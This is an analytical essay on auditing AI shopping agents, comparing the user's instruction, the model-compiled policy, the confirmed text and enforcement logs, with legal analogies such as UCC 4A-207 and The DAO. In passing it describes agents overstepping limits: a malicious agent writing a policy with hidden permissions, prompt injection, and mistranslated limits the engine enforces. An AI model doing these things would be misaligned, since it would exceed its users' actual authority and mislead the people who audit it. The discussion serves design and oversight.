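# Compiled policy or original instruction: which record should govern when an AI agent's actions are audited

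## What is recorded when an agent is given a task, and where the records disagree

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks through other software, such as searching a shop's catalogue, filling a basket and paying. People give agents these tasks in ordinary language, which is a poor basis for controlling software because a shop's server cannot test a payment against the word "cheap". Some companies therefore use a language model to translate the person's instruction into a short formal policy. A separate program, the policy engine, checks each of the agent's actions against that policy and permits or blocks it.

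Several records may then describe what the person authorised. The source instruction is the user's own words, with as much of the conversation as a reader needs to understand them. The compiled policy is the set of machine-checkable rules that the model generated from those words. The confirmed text is a readable description that some systems show the user for approval. The enforcement log lists which actions the policy engine allowed and which it denied. A divergence is a case where an action falls within one of these records but outside another. The governing record is the one that prevails when someone has to judge the agent in such a case. The principal (the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts) and the agent provider (the company that runs the agent and usually the model that writes the policy) may well want different records to govern.

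AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, already sells this technique. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes a service that converts customers' natural-language rules into Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. A gateway then intercepts traffic between the agent and its tools and evaluates each request against the stored policies. An administrator typically writes these rules for a company's agents. For a private person who sends an agent shopping, the fullest worked example is in *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu and Zhu, 2025). Liu and Zhu, who work at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, submitted it in November 2025 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that lapses after six months and has no standing as a standard.

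### From the spoken words to the log

Liu and Zhu build on OAuth, the standard behind the screen where a website asks a user whether another program may use their account. The authorization server asks the user for permission and gives the program an access token, which is a signed file. The resource server, here the shop's purchasing interface, checks the token and either executes the program's request or refuses it.

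In the example, a user tells a personal assistant, "Buy something cheap on Nov 11 night". The assistant's client software stores the sentence with a timestamp and a note that it came by voice, and signs the result. The signature shows only that nobody has altered this transcript since. The agent then parses the sentence and writes a proposal for one purchase at one shop address, with a condition on price and hour. It signs the proposal, sends it to the authorization server and directs the user to that server's consent page, where the user reviews the original sentence and the proposed operation, and approves. The server issues a token with the signed sentence, the condition, a readable description and an "audit trail" that repeats both texts and adds the time of the user's approval. The agent then presents the token with each request, and the resource server enforces the condition.

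| Stage | Record | Who writes it | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | Source instruction | The user speaks, the client transcribes | The client |
| Policy generated | Proposal with the condition | The agent | The agent |
| Text shown | Confirmed text | Presumably the authorization server | The authorization server, within the token |
| Approval given | Time of approval | Presumably the authorization server | The authorization server, within the token |
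| Policy enforced | Token with the condition | The authorization server, from the proposal | The authorization server |
| Action logged | Enforcement log | The resource server | Not specified |

The user appears only once in this table, as a speaker, and never as a signer. Liu and Zhu are also inconsistent about the top row. Their sample credential names the client as issuer and points to the client's key, but one step of their workflow has the authorization server generate the credential. The difference would matter to an investigator because the client is the agent provider's software, and the provider has a stake in how the sentence reads.

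They do not specify a log. With co-authors at Cisco and the identity company Okta, they addressed the later stages in two drafts of June 2026. *Rego Policy Language for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different policy language, Rego, and recommends that the resource server log four things for each decision: the policy's identifier, a hash or summary of the input, the result (allow or deny) and the time. None of these comes from the user's words, so an auditor who has only the log can establish that the engine allowed a purchase under a certain policy, but not what anyone asked for.

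The other draft, *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), covers the approval. It requires the authorization server to record and sign the exact text on the consent page, how the user confirmed it (a button, a PIN, a fingerprint) and when. Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the signature proves the server recorded a confirmation but does not independently prove that the user consented, because the same server runs the consent page and holds the signing key. The resource server cannot check the text either, since it was not party to the exchange. For stronger proof, they suggest signatures on the user's side or independent audits of the consent process. Some delegations have no confirmed text at all, because the program obtains its token with no user at the screen.

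Payment systems come closer to a record signed by the user. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies how agents make purchases, and its central record is the mandate, a signed credential that states what the agent may buy or pay. A shopping agent writes the contents. A "Trusted Surface", a screen that must run on deterministic code without a language model, shows them to the user and obtains the signature. If the user will be absent at the time of purchase, they approve a set of constraints in advance. The agent later signs the particular purchase with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check it against the constraints. A trusted agent provider may also vouch for the mandate in place of the user. The specification does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants, so the signature covers the agent's version of the instruction rather than the user's original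 words.

### The instruction of 11 November

The condition in Liu and Zhu's example is one line of CEL, a small language for writing conditions: `transaction.amount <= 50.0 && time.hour < 6`. It requires an amount of at most 50 and an hour before six in the morning. The token containing it permits one purchase, takes effect at 10:10 UTC on 11 November 2025 and expires at 06:00 on 16 November. The confirmed text is "Purchase items under $50 during the Dec 11 night (00:00–06:00)".

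Suppose the agent spends exactly $50 at 03:00 on 14 November. The engine allows the purchase because the amount is not above 50, the hour is three, the token is in force and the agent has not used it before. But the user asked for the night of 11 November, so the purchase is three days late. It also violates the confirmed text on both the date and the price, which had to be under $50.

Suppose the agent finds a $20 item at 23:30 on 11 November. Most people would accept this as something cheap on the night of the 11th. The engine denies the purchase because 23 is not less than 6. If the agent tries again half an hour later, the purchase goes through, but a one-day offer would have ended by then.

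The month in the confirmed text is almost certainly a slip. Every other date in the example falls in November, and version 02 of the draft, *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), changed the text to refer to a "Nov 11 promotion (valid until 23:59)". This wording also suggests that Liu, Zhu and Krishnan had purchases like the evening one in mind. The first version contains other clerical oddities. The user's sentence is timestamped thirteen hours after the token it led to, the approval comes fifteen minutes after the token it authorises, and a second pair of validity dates in the token's outer layer falls in 2024. The example illustrates a file format, so it would be unfair to treat these oddities as failures of a language model.

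If the wrong month is taken literally, though, no purchase can satisfy both the confirmed text and the policy, because the token expires more than three weeks before 11 December. Correcting the month does not make the records agree. The purchase of 14 November is still on the wrong day and costs a cent too much. The purchase at 23:30 still falls outside the hours in the confirmed text, and the engine still denies it.

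The gaps that remain after the correction are more typical of translation, and each has a different cause. "Cheap" doesn't specify a number, so the agent must supply one, and 50 is a default that the user never mentioned. The condition also omits the currency. The dollar sign appears only in the confirmed text, so an auditor couldn't learn the currency from the policy alone. A price of exactly $50 satisfies "at most 50" but not "under $50", a distinction that people ignore but software enforces. "Items under $50" could cover a basket of three items at $40 each, but the condition excludes it because it applies to the whole transaction.

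"Night" is harder because, in everyday speech, the night of the 11th runs from that evening into the small hours of the 12th. The agent's rule covers only the small hours. It also doesn't specify a time zone. For a user in Shanghai, eight hours ahead of UTC, an engine that uses UTC would permit purchases between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. local time.

The gap that allowed the purchase of 14 November is the hardest of them to see. The condition contains no date. Only the permission's validity period does. In the agent's proposal, that period ran from 10:00 on 10 November to 06:00 on 11 November. Combined with the rule about the hour, this left only the early hours of the 11th, a defensible reading of the request. The authorization server's token has the same condition but a different period. In UTC, the new combination excludes every permissible hour of 11 November and allows the mornings of the 12th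 to the 16th instead. Comparing the condition with the user's sentence line by line would not explain the result, because the error comes from how two settings in different parts of the file interact.

The example is invented and gives no error rate, but it shows what an auditor has to work with. Liu and Zhu expected such disputes, and they intend the audit trail to help an investigator determine whether the fault lay in ambiguous input, misinterpretation by the system or a misleading interface. The trail includes a label for the amount of interpretation, which is "medium" in the example. Liu and colleagues later defined the scale: "none" for exact parameters, "low" for minor defaults such as a quantity of one, "medium" for significant interpretation of qualitative terms, and "high" for expanding a broad goal into a plan with many steps. In their illustration of "medium", a request for cheap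 headphones becomes a price limit of $50. An investigator can see from the label that the request was interpreted, but not which word was involved. Neither draft has a rule for which record prevails once the investigator has found that word.

### Conformance and fidelity

Conformance means that an action stayed within the compiled policy, and fidelity means that the policy permits and forbids the same things as the source instruction. The $50 purchase on 14 November conformed, but the policy lacked fidelity because it permitted a purchase that the instruction did not. The denial at 23:30 also resulted from a lack of fidelity. The engine applied the policy correctly, but the policy blocked something the user had asked for.

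Software can determine whether a purchase conforms to the policy. Given the policy, the token and the purchase details, an engine returns an answer, and an auditor can run the same test a year later and expect the same result. The auditor also needs to know settings such as the engine's time zone. If the log holds only a hash of the input, the auditor can use it to check details supplied by someone else, but cannot recover them from it. Careful engineering can solve these record-keeping problems.

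Fidelity has no comparable test, although systems perform checks that are easy to mistake for one. After the language model produces a Cedar policy, AWS verifies it in two stages. In one, the service validates the policy against a schema to make sure that it refers to tools and parameters that exist. In the other, an analyser encodes the policy as a mathematical formula and looks for defects. These checks are valuable, but a well-formed rule with the wrong hours in it could pass both. The fidelity check, which compares the policy with what its author wanted, is a separate step that AWS leaves to customers. Its documentation tells them to "Verify generated policies match your requirements".

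The OAuth drafts have the same gap. Liu and colleagues require the authorization server to check that a Rego policy is syntactically valid, that it contains the rule the engine will query, that it includes no dangerous operations, and that the actions and addresses declared alongside it stay within the client's registered permissions. None of these checks involves the user's sentence. They also note that comparing two Rego policies, to see whether one permits only what the other permits, is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can do it correctly for every pair. Comparing a policy with an English sentence is even less promising, because the sentence has no agreed formal meaning.

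Even so, the same paper describes the policy as "a formal expression of human intent". That is true when the translation is good, but it is an odd assumption in a design where the agent proposes the rules that will bind it. The paper also warns that a malicious agent could write a policy that looks restrictive but contains hidden permissions. The remedies it proposes are light automated analysis, organisational rules on what each client may do and, where the server asks for it, the user's consent. But the user normally sees a description in words, so the user's approval extends to the policy only as far as the description matches it, and in the 11 November example it does not.

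### Three senses of "authoritative"

Engineers who call the compiled policy authoritative usually mean that it is the record the software follows. Only the policy can be authoritative in this sense, because an engine cannot execute the user's words or the confirmed text. In *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that the policy "takes precedence" over OAuth scopes, which are older and coarser permission lists. They do not claim that it takes precedence over what the user said.

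A record can also be authoritative as evidence, meaning that an investigator may rely on it to establish what happened. In the framework draft, the policy defines "what operations are allowed", and the authorization server's signed record provides proof of "what the user agreed to". The weight of each record depends on who wrote it and who could have forged it. A record that no engine reads, such as the signed transcript of the user's sentence, may still be the best evidence on some points. Under AP2, an investigator who has verified the mandates and the matching receipts may use them as evidence of what the user and each of the other parties saw, but AP2 does not list them as evidence of what the user meant.

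In the remaining sense, a record is authoritative if it determines who bears the $50 loss. The technical documents do not specify this. AP2 places the details of dispute resolution outside its scope, and Liu and colleagues leave liability to agreements among the participating organisations. The omission is reasonable, since a file format cannot allocate losses among strangers. Enforcing a policy does not show that the policy is good evidence of what the user wanted, and even good evidence of what the user wanted does not by itself settle who pays. An agent provider that answers a complaint about the 14 November purchase with a log entry marked "allow" has shown only that the engine enforced the policy.

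The dispute over which record should govern is about evidence and liability, and there are four positions. The first is that the compiled policy should govern because it alone fixed a definite answer before the agent acted, which would make the purchase of 14 November authorised. The second is that the user's words should take priority because they are the only record the principal wrote. Under this position, the same purchase was unauthorised and the 23:30 denial was a failure of service. The third is that the confirmed text should govern because it was the last statement the user saw and approved. In the example, that text rules out both purchases, even with the month corrected. The fourth is to keep both the policy and the user's words, with a rule for conflicts between them. The agent would then be responsible for following the policy, and whoever produced the translation would be responsible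 for making it faithful to the user's words.

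## The case for letting the compiled policy govern

If the compiled policy governs, an auditor only has to check whether the policy permitted a disputed purchase. The user in the November example may have a complaint against whoever translated the instruction, but cannot disown the purchase of the 14th. The first argument for this rule, which looks hard on the user, is that the shop, the bank and the card network took no part in the conversation and had only the policy to go by.

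### What the policy offers to outsiders

The policy was the rule in force when the agent acted. In the November example, the shop's server could test the purchase against the condition in the token, but not against the user's sentence. An auditor who later judges the sale by that sentence holds the shop to a standard it could not have applied. Letting the policy govern also restrains the agent provider. If the agent finds a way around the engine and spends $60, the provider cannot argue afterwards that $60 is still cheap.

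Software also gives the same answer each time it receives the same input. In Liu and colleagues' design, the resource server denies a request unless the engine returns "true", so an undefined result or an engine failure also leads to a denial. People who interpret "cheap" after the event cannot be as consistent, because they know how the purchase turned out, and a user who regrets it may honestly remember asking for something narrower. However, the resource server assembles the input itself from the request, the token and circumstances such as time and location, and Liu and colleagues leave the input's structure to an agreement between the client and the server. Two shops with different conventions about time zones could therefore give different answers under one policy.

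The policy also existed before the dispute. The authorization server signs the token before the agent uses it, so neither the user nor the provider can revise the policy once they know what went wrong. This is a good reason to prefer the policy to a user's later account of what they meant, but a weak reason to prefer it to the original instruction, because Liu and Zhu's design also records and signs that instruction before the purchase.

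The policy in force may also have been written after the task began. Under the Rego draft, a shop that refuses a request can return a machine-readable list of the constraints it requires. The agent can then write a new policy that meets them and apply for a new token. The shop may require the user's explicit consent to the new policy, but the field for this is optional. After a few refusals, the policy could reflect the shops' requirements more than anything the user said.

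The best argument for the policy is that merchants and banks rely on it. If it governs, a shop can deal with an agent without knowing anything about the user. Merchants and banks see the policy but not the conversation, as the designers of payment systems intend. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the content of users' prompts among the sensitive information that the protocol should protect. The agent may disclose only the parts of a mandate that a particular merchant or payment company needs for its check. If the user's words could override the policy, a merchant who had checked everything correctly could still lose the sale because of a sentence that the protocol kept from it. Merchants might respond by demanding to see the conversation, charging more for agents' orders or refusing them.

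This argument applies only to parties that relied on the policy without knowing what the user had said. That includes the shop and the bank but not the agent provider, whose software received the user's words and wrote the policy from them. Reliance therefore supports letting the policy govern disputes between the user and the shop, but the provider can't use it to answer a user who complains about how the software translated their words.

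### How current designs treat the user's words

AP2, which Google created, shows how payment designs have moved towards the policy. In version 0.1, a user who would be absent at the time of purchase signed an "Intent Mandate", which had a field for a description in ordinary language. In the sample mandate, this field reads "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". The sample sets no price limit and leaves the fields for merchants and product codes empty. Its only other terms are that the purchase must be refundable, that the mandate expires at a set time and that the user need not confirm the cart.

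The sample cart in the same document contains one item, "Cool Shoes Max", at $120. Software could check the expiry time, but someone had to read English to decide whether these were cool red shoes in the user's size, and the cart mentions neither colour nor size.

Even in version 0.1, the sentence did not have to be the user's own. According to AP2's *Core Concepts*, the mandate held the agent's understanding of the user's prompt, in natural language. The sample is in the first person and looks like a quotation, but the agent could have written a paraphrase for the user to sign. An auditor could have compared the purchase with that sentence, but it might not have been in the user's words.

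Version 0.2 drops the field. Verifiers now test typed constraints, each with fixed fields and a defined method of evaluation. AP2 defines two for the checkout, covering merchants and items, and eight for the payment, including the amount, permitted payees, total budget and dates. Verifiers must evaluate the constraints with deterministic code, even if the merchant uses an AI agent to talk to customers. An agent cannot add "cool" as a constraint, because a verifier must fail any constraint of an unrecognized type.

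The new version also changes when the interpretation happens. Under version 0.1, the agent could leave "cool red shoes" open until it found a pair. Under version 0.2, a mandate can limit the choice of product only if the agent lists the acceptable products by identifier before the user signs. AP2's sample lists one product, a gold trainer in women's size 9, with a limit of $200 and one hour to buy it. Any judgement about what counts as cool happens before the user signs, in a part of the process that AP2 leaves outside its scope.

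The version 0.2 schemas still contain some free text, but only as labels. Every item has a title, every merchant has a name, and a payment method may have a description for display to the user. There is no field for the user's request. The labels do not affect the check on items, because the merchant matches items by identifier, not title. In one of AP2's examples, the identifier BAB1234 has the title "Red Style" and FAF1234 has the title "Blue Style". If an agent attached the title "Red Style" to the blue shoe's identifier, the merchant's software would accept a cart containing the blue shoe. AP2 allows others to define new types of mandate, so a later design could include the user's words, but the published types do not.

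Typed fields can be ambiguous too. AP2 defines the maximum in its amount constraint as a whole number of cents. The short example beneath the definition gives 100.50, which looks like dollars, while the full sample mandate uses 20000 for its $200 limit. Any one engine will interpret the field consistently, but engineers who followed different examples could build engines that disagree by a factor of a hundred.

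When a dispute arises, AP2 has the investigator repeat the checks that the parties made at the time of sale. The investigator

- tests the cart against the constraints again;
- recomputes the hash of the cart that the merchant signed;
- confirms that the checkout receipt refers to this checkout mandate;
- verifies that the payment mandate belongs to the same cart;
- confirms that the payment receipt refers to this payment mandate.

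All five steps test conformance or the integrity of the records. If a user complains that they asked for something else, nothing in these files will support the complaint. AP2's FAQ says that an adjudicator, such as a card network, can compare the mandate the user signed with the details in dispute to "help determine" who is accountable. The mandate is therefore evidence to weigh, and AP2 does not require the adjudicator to decide by it.

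Mastercard took a similar course in March 2026, when it published Verifiable Intent, a draft specification developed with Google and aligned with AP2. It describes a chain of signatures in which a credential provider vouches for the key on the user's device, the device signs the user's constraints and names the agent's key, and the agent signs the final cart and payment. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, presents the result as a "shared source of truth" about what the user authorised that all parties can rely on in a dispute.

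Software can enforce only part of that record. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), software verifies the amount, payee and merchant at the time of purchase, while the product's name, brand, colour and size provide "informational context". In one example, the user asks, "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse". An agent that spent $350 or went to another shop would fail the check, but one that bought a child's racket for an adult might pass unless the user's constraints also listed the acceptable products.

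Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, gives buying "a specific item in the right size" as a typical task for an agent, but size is one of the details the software does not enforce. This is because a card network can compare two sums of money with certainty, whereas sizes and colours vary between manufacturers. But it means the record is most dependable where a translation is least likely to go wrong.

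The Rego draft describes the policy in stronger terms than the other two designs do. Liu and colleagues call it both a formal expression of human intent and a "behavioral constraint contract". The user need not be a party to this contract, since some delegations involve no user. The authorization server approves it based on what the client registered for, the organisation's own rules, the user's consent and the details of the token request.

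Liu and colleagues let the server add administrative details to an approved policy, but forbid it to change the policy's meaning without consent from the client, which is the agent's side. This rule protects the meaning of the policy the agent drafted. They include no equivalent rule to protect the meaning of the user's instruction.

None of these documents gives the policy legal priority. Mastercard's specification, like AP2, leaves dispute resolution out of scope, and it includes a disclaimer that it is not legal advice. The Rego draft covers only what a server should enforce and log. A rule that the policy governs disputes would have to come from a contract, a card network's terms or a statute. Such rules have existed, and two of them show what happens when a machine-readable record outranks a human-readable one.

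### The account number and The DAO

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the American states have enacted, covers wire transfers and similar payments, mostly between businesses. Section 4A-207 deals with payment orders that identify the recipient by a name and an account number belonging to different people. Suppose a company orders a payment to Harbor Steel but gives Jones's account number, and the receiving bank credits Jones. The section lets the bank rely on the number if it did not know about the mismatch, and the bank has no duty to check for one.

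The official comment on the section explains that banks process most orders by machine, using the account number, without anyone reading the order. Requiring banks to compare names would bring back the manual work that automation removed. AP2's product identifier corresponds to the account number, and the product title corresponds to the name. The identifier is for software and the title is for people, and the software acts on the identifier alone.

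Under the section, the bank can rely on the number unless it knows that the name and the number refer to different people. The company that sent the order does not have to pay for it if the company proves that Jones had no right to the money, unless its own bank shows that it warned the company beforehand that payment might go by number alone. The payer may be able to recover the money from Jones under the general law on mistaken payments. The number therefore determines only whether the receiving bank did its job, not whom the company meant to pay or who should end up with the money.

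Applied to agents, a rule like this would protect a shop that honoured the policy without knowing what the user had said. It would do little for an agent provider, which had both the instruction and the policy. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the company in the example supplied both the name and the account number, whereas an agent's user supplies only the instruction and the agent supplies the rest. Article 4A also leaves most consumer transfers to a separate federal statute, so it was written mainly for businesses, which can be expected to check an account number before sending a large sum.

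The DAO gave the machine-readable record much more authority. It was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. In the spring of 2016, investors put in ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million. The fund's website explained in English how the program worked. Investors who accepted the fund's terms agreed that these explanations were "merely offered for educational purposes" and that, if they conflicted with the program, "The DAO's code controls".

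The program let investors leave with their share, but it sent the money before reducing their balance. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited this order with a program that responded to each payment by requesting another withdrawal before the balance changed. It collected the same share many times and moved about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund, worth about $50 million at the time.

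Nobody who had read the English explanation would have thought this possible. Under the terms, however, the attacker could claim that each withdrawal was permitted because the code had allowed it. Someone soon made this argument in an anonymous letter in the attacker's name, but nobody established who had written it.

The ether went into an account that the attacker could not withdraw from for several weeks, while Ethereum's users and developers argued about whether to intervene. On 20 July most of them adopted an altered version of the ledger (a "hard fork") that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it. A minority held that the code should govern regardless of the result, and they kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

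The fork shows how little support the ranking had once the code diverged from its purpose and caused a large loss. It does not show that the terms were invalid, because it was a collective decision and not a legal ruling. A supporter of the compiled policy can fairly reply that this was a rare emergency and that ordinary transactions on Ethereum stood. But The DAO's terms contained no exception for emergencies, and the people who controlled the ledger had to create one after the loss. A rule that lets the compiled policy govern would need to specify its exceptions in advance, as section 4A-207 does for a bank that knows of the mismatch.

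### A signed record of a wrong translation

The main objection to letting the policy govern is that signatures and deterministic engines preserve a policy without making it correct. In AP2's sample mandate, the shoe size is part of the product identifier, which ends in "womens_9_0". Suppose the user asked for size 8, but the agent wrote the identifier for size 9 and the user signed without noticing. The merchant finds the identifier in the mandate, the price is below the limit, and the receipts match. If an investigator repeats AP2's checks a year later, they will all succeed, even though the user never requested this purchase.

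AP2's stated safeguard against agents that misread their users is the principle of "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action": transactions should rest on signed proof of what the user wants and not only on a language model's output. But when the user will be absent, the agent infers the constraints before asking the user to sign them, so the inference still happens, but before any merchant or bank begins to check.

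AP2's own security assumptions make the objection more serious. The protocol assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker, yet an agent drafts the mandate. The documentation answers that enforcement limits the damage even when the model chooses badly, which is a real advantage of having a policy. If the policy allows only $200 and a single named shop, buying the wrong shoe size can cost the user at most $200. This answer is less convincing when the agent has mistranslated the limit itself, because the engine will enforce the wrong limit just as reliably.

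Supporters of the policy have a good reply, which is to ask the user to approve it. AP2 requires this for purchases the agent will make in the user's absence. The agent must repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the user must confirm it and authenticate, for example with a fingerprint. The policy then no longer rests on the agent's guess alone, because the user has adopted it. The shop also has better reason to rely on a policy the user has approved than on one only the agent has seen.

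When the user is present for the purchase, this reply answers most of the objection. The user sees the finished cart, with the item and the price, on AP2's trusted display and signs for that cart, so there is no general rule to misunderstand. The user can still overlook a wrong size, but that is a specific detail of the product, and a person who knows what they asked for is well placed to spot it.

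Approval is a weaker safeguard when the policy covers future purchases. A user can check a value on the screen, such as a $200 limit or a shop's name, but will find it much harder to notice that a value is missing. In the November example, the condition had no date, and the dates that mattered were in another part of the token. A careful user could have read the whole condition, approved it and still ended up with a purchase on the 14th. Product identifiers raise a similar problem because most people can understand only the title, which the merchant's software does not use.

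Policies written in code are even harder to approve. Liu and colleagues recommend a limit of 4 kilobytes for a Rego policy that travels inside a token, which leaves room for a page or two of dense rules. The hidden permissions they warn of could come from how Rego handles negation, which treats a condition as satisfied when the engine cannot prove its opposite. Reading the policy would probably not reveal them. The DAO's code was public and its investors had about $150 million at stake, but the fatal mistake, two operations in the wrong order, was still there on the day of the attack. A shopper who spends half a minute reviewing a policy on a phone is unlikely to catch that kind of mistake.

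Most systems will therefore ask the user to approve a description of the policy instead. If the description differs from the policy, the shop can still say it relied on the policy in good faith, but the agent provider cannot say the user approved the policy, because the user never saw it.

As a further safeguard, AP2 lets a merchant refuse to proceed until the user confirms the purchase. The merchant can do this when it is unsure whether it can meet the user's needs, for instance because the request does not name a specific product. This helps when a mandate is vague and the merchant can see that something is missing, but not when the mandate is precise and wrong. If the user asked for size 8 and the mandate is for size 9, it looks complete to the merchant, and only the user's original message shows the mistake.

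## The case for letting the user's words govern

If the user's words govern, an auditor investigating the size 9 shoes starts from the message asking for size 8 and treats the mandate as the provider's attempt to carry it out. On this view, the purchase was unauthorised, even though the signatures and receipts match.

Only the user can give an agent permission to spend the user's money. The compiled policy is a translation of that permission, usually made by the agent provider's own model. If the translation overrode the original, a provider could expand its own authority by translating badly. Two assistants might receive the same request for "something cheap", and the one whose model interpreted "cheap" more loosely would have permission to spend more. This could happen without any dishonesty, but a provider has commercial reasons to prefer a loose policy, because it leads to fewer refused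 purchases and fewer questions to the user.

### What a reasonable agent would have understood

Courts have long decided what human agents, such as a broker who sells shares or an employee who buys supplies, may do. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises the American rules in its Restatements, which courts often follow although they are not statutes. Under section 2.01 of its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority if, "at the time of taking action", the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the action. That belief must accord with the principal's "manifestations", meaning the words or conduct that expressed the wish.

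Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces with worked examples, explains when an agent's reading of an instruction is reasonable. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning counts. Otherwise the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would read the word in context, given the circumstances the agent knows about and its duty of loyalty. The agent's authority also covers steps the task requires but the principal never mentioned. For example, a driver taking a package across the country for a principal may buy petrol on the principal's behalf.

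Under this test, the purchase at 03:00 on 14 November was outside the agent's actual authority. The user had said "Buy something cheap on Nov 11 night", and nobody who had heard that would think the user still wanted a purchase three days later. The token permitted it, but the user did not write the token's validity period. The agent did have actual authority to make the $20 purchase that the engine denied at 23:30 on 11 November.

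The price is harder to judge. Fifty dollars may be a reasonable reading of "cheap" for headphones but not for a phone cable. If the user had told the same assistant in October that "cheap" meant under $20, that limit would apply, because the agent knew what the user meant. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations therefore has more to take into account than one that doesn't.

The test applies at the moment of action, so it also covers a user who changes their mind. Suppose the user writes on 12 November, "Forget it, I found one". Under the Restatement, the agent's authority ends once it has notice of the message. The token would remain valid until the 16th unless someone revoked it, and an auditor who looked only at the policy would treat a purchase made after the message as permitted.

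The Restatement also supports the argument about bad translations. Actual authority arises from the principal's words or conduct, so an agent cannot create it by writing a document in its own favour. Open Casebook gives the case of *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), in which a lawyer who handled a client's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it, so the other side could not enforce it.

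Outsiders can sometimes win under apparent authority, which the Restatement also recognises. It lets an agent bind the principal to a third party who reasonably believes that the agent has authority, if that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. A shop could argue that it relied on a token that resulted from the user's approval of a request at the authorization server. If a court agreed, the user would be bound to the shop for the purchase of 14 November, but the agent would still have breached its duty to the user to act only within its actual authority.

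Agency law is difficult to apply to software because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, and a program is not a person. The provider is the obvious candidate for agent, but it may state in its terms of service that it acts for nobody. In that case, a user could not assume that the rule applies, though a contract or a payment network could adopt it as a model.

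### When an original outranks its copy

American federal law has its own source text and derived text. The Statutes at Large contain the acts of Congress as passed. The United States Code rearranges the general and permanent laws by subject so that people can find them. Under section 204 of title 1 of the Code, *Codes and Supplements as evidence of the laws of United States*, the Code's text establishes the law "prima facie", which means that a court presumes it correct until someone shows otherwise.

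The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Stephan v. United States* (1943), applied an earlier version of this rule to a man whom a federal court had sentenced to death for treason. Stephan claimed a right to appeal directly to the Supreme Court under a section in the 1940 edition of the Code that granted such appeals in every capital case. Congress had created that right in 1889 and withdrawn it in 1911, but the old words had stayed in one edition after another. The Court called this "immaterial" and refused the appeal, because the Code cannot prevail over the Statutes at Large when the two are inconsistent.

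The original prevailed there even though Stephan had no part in the copying error and was citing an official text. But Stephan had not acted in reliance on that text, as a shop does when it ships goods, so the case is better authority against a provider than against a merchant.

A copy can be useful even if the original outranks it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The United States Code* gives the example of a section of the Social Security Act that Congress has amended more than 40 times since 1982. Assembling the current text from the original acts would be impractical, so people use the Code and check the Statutes when they suspect an error. A compiled policy could have the same standing. The engine would enforce it, and an auditor would presume it correct until the user produced the original instruction and showed that the two differed.

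The same document describes an exception that supporters of the compiled policy can cite. Congress has enacted 27 titles of the Code as law in their own right and repealed the earlier acts that they restated. The text of those titles has the same evidentiary standing as the Statutes at Large. A derived text can therefore gain equal standing with the original if the original's author adopts it. A user could in principle adopt a compiled policy in the same way, but most users would approve only a description of it, whereas Congress enacts the codified text itself.

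Cheques provide another precedent. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 3-114*, which enacts a section of the Uniform Commercial Code, ranks an instrument's contradictory terms. Typewriting prevails over print, handwriting over both, and "words prevail over numbers". Courts have applied the rule about words and numbers to ordinary contracts. Adams Drafting's *Using Words or Digits to Express Numbers* (2025) describes a 2019 Delaware case about a licence that gave a company "fifteen (30) days" to fix a default. The court chose fifteen, reasoning that a drafting error is less likely in words than in figures. This rule is the reverse of the one for wire transfers, which lets a bank go by the account number.

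The cheque rule is easy to apply too broadly. The words and figures on a cheque are equally exact, so if they differ, one of them must be wrong. An instruction to spend "forty dollars" conflicts with a policy limit of 400 in the same way. But a limit of 50 doesn't contradict "cheap", because it makes a vague word specific. Always following the words can also enforce a mistake. Adams Drafting's *The Texas Court of Appeals on Words-and-Digits Inconsistency* describes a loan document that stated the principal as $1,007,000 in words and a different sum in digits. The appeal court followed the words and refused to consider outside evidence. An auditor who reads one sentence of a user's instruction and ignores the rest of the conversation could make the same kind of mistake.

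Contract law has a more flexible remedy for such mistakes. If a landlord and a tenant agree on a rent of $2,000 a month and the typist adds a zero, a court can "reform" the lease, meaning correct it to match the agreement, and then enforce the corrected version. The party who wants the correction usually needs clear and convincing evidence of the earlier agreement, a heavier burden than most civil claims require. Courts generally will not correct a document at the expense of an outsider who relied on it in good faith. Careless reading does not usually defeat the claim, which would help the user who signed for size 9 without noticing. The provider might reply that its software never interpreted the request as size 8, so there was no earlier agreement to restore. That reply is weak if the message said "size 8" and the software accepted the task without requesting clarification.

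### What several translations do to an instruction

In these precedents, someone can compare the copy with the original. That becomes harder when one agent passes a task to another and each restates it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, an Internet-Draft from the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. They follow a request from the user's language to a structured statement, then to constraints, then to rules that software can enforce, and finally to the parameters of a particular action. They argue that fidelity degrades along the way and that the original meaning may no longer be recoverable from the rules alone.

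Some of the loss occurs when agents receive only part of the conversation. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, which Jiang and colleagues use as an illustration, each agent in a chain receives the previous agent's full conversation by default. A developer can instead configure an agent to receive only the previous agent's replies, in which case a limit the user stated at the start disappears unless every agent repeats it. Meaning can also drift when each agent reads an ambiguous phrase a little differently. Every message is well formed, but the final action is outside what the user asked for.

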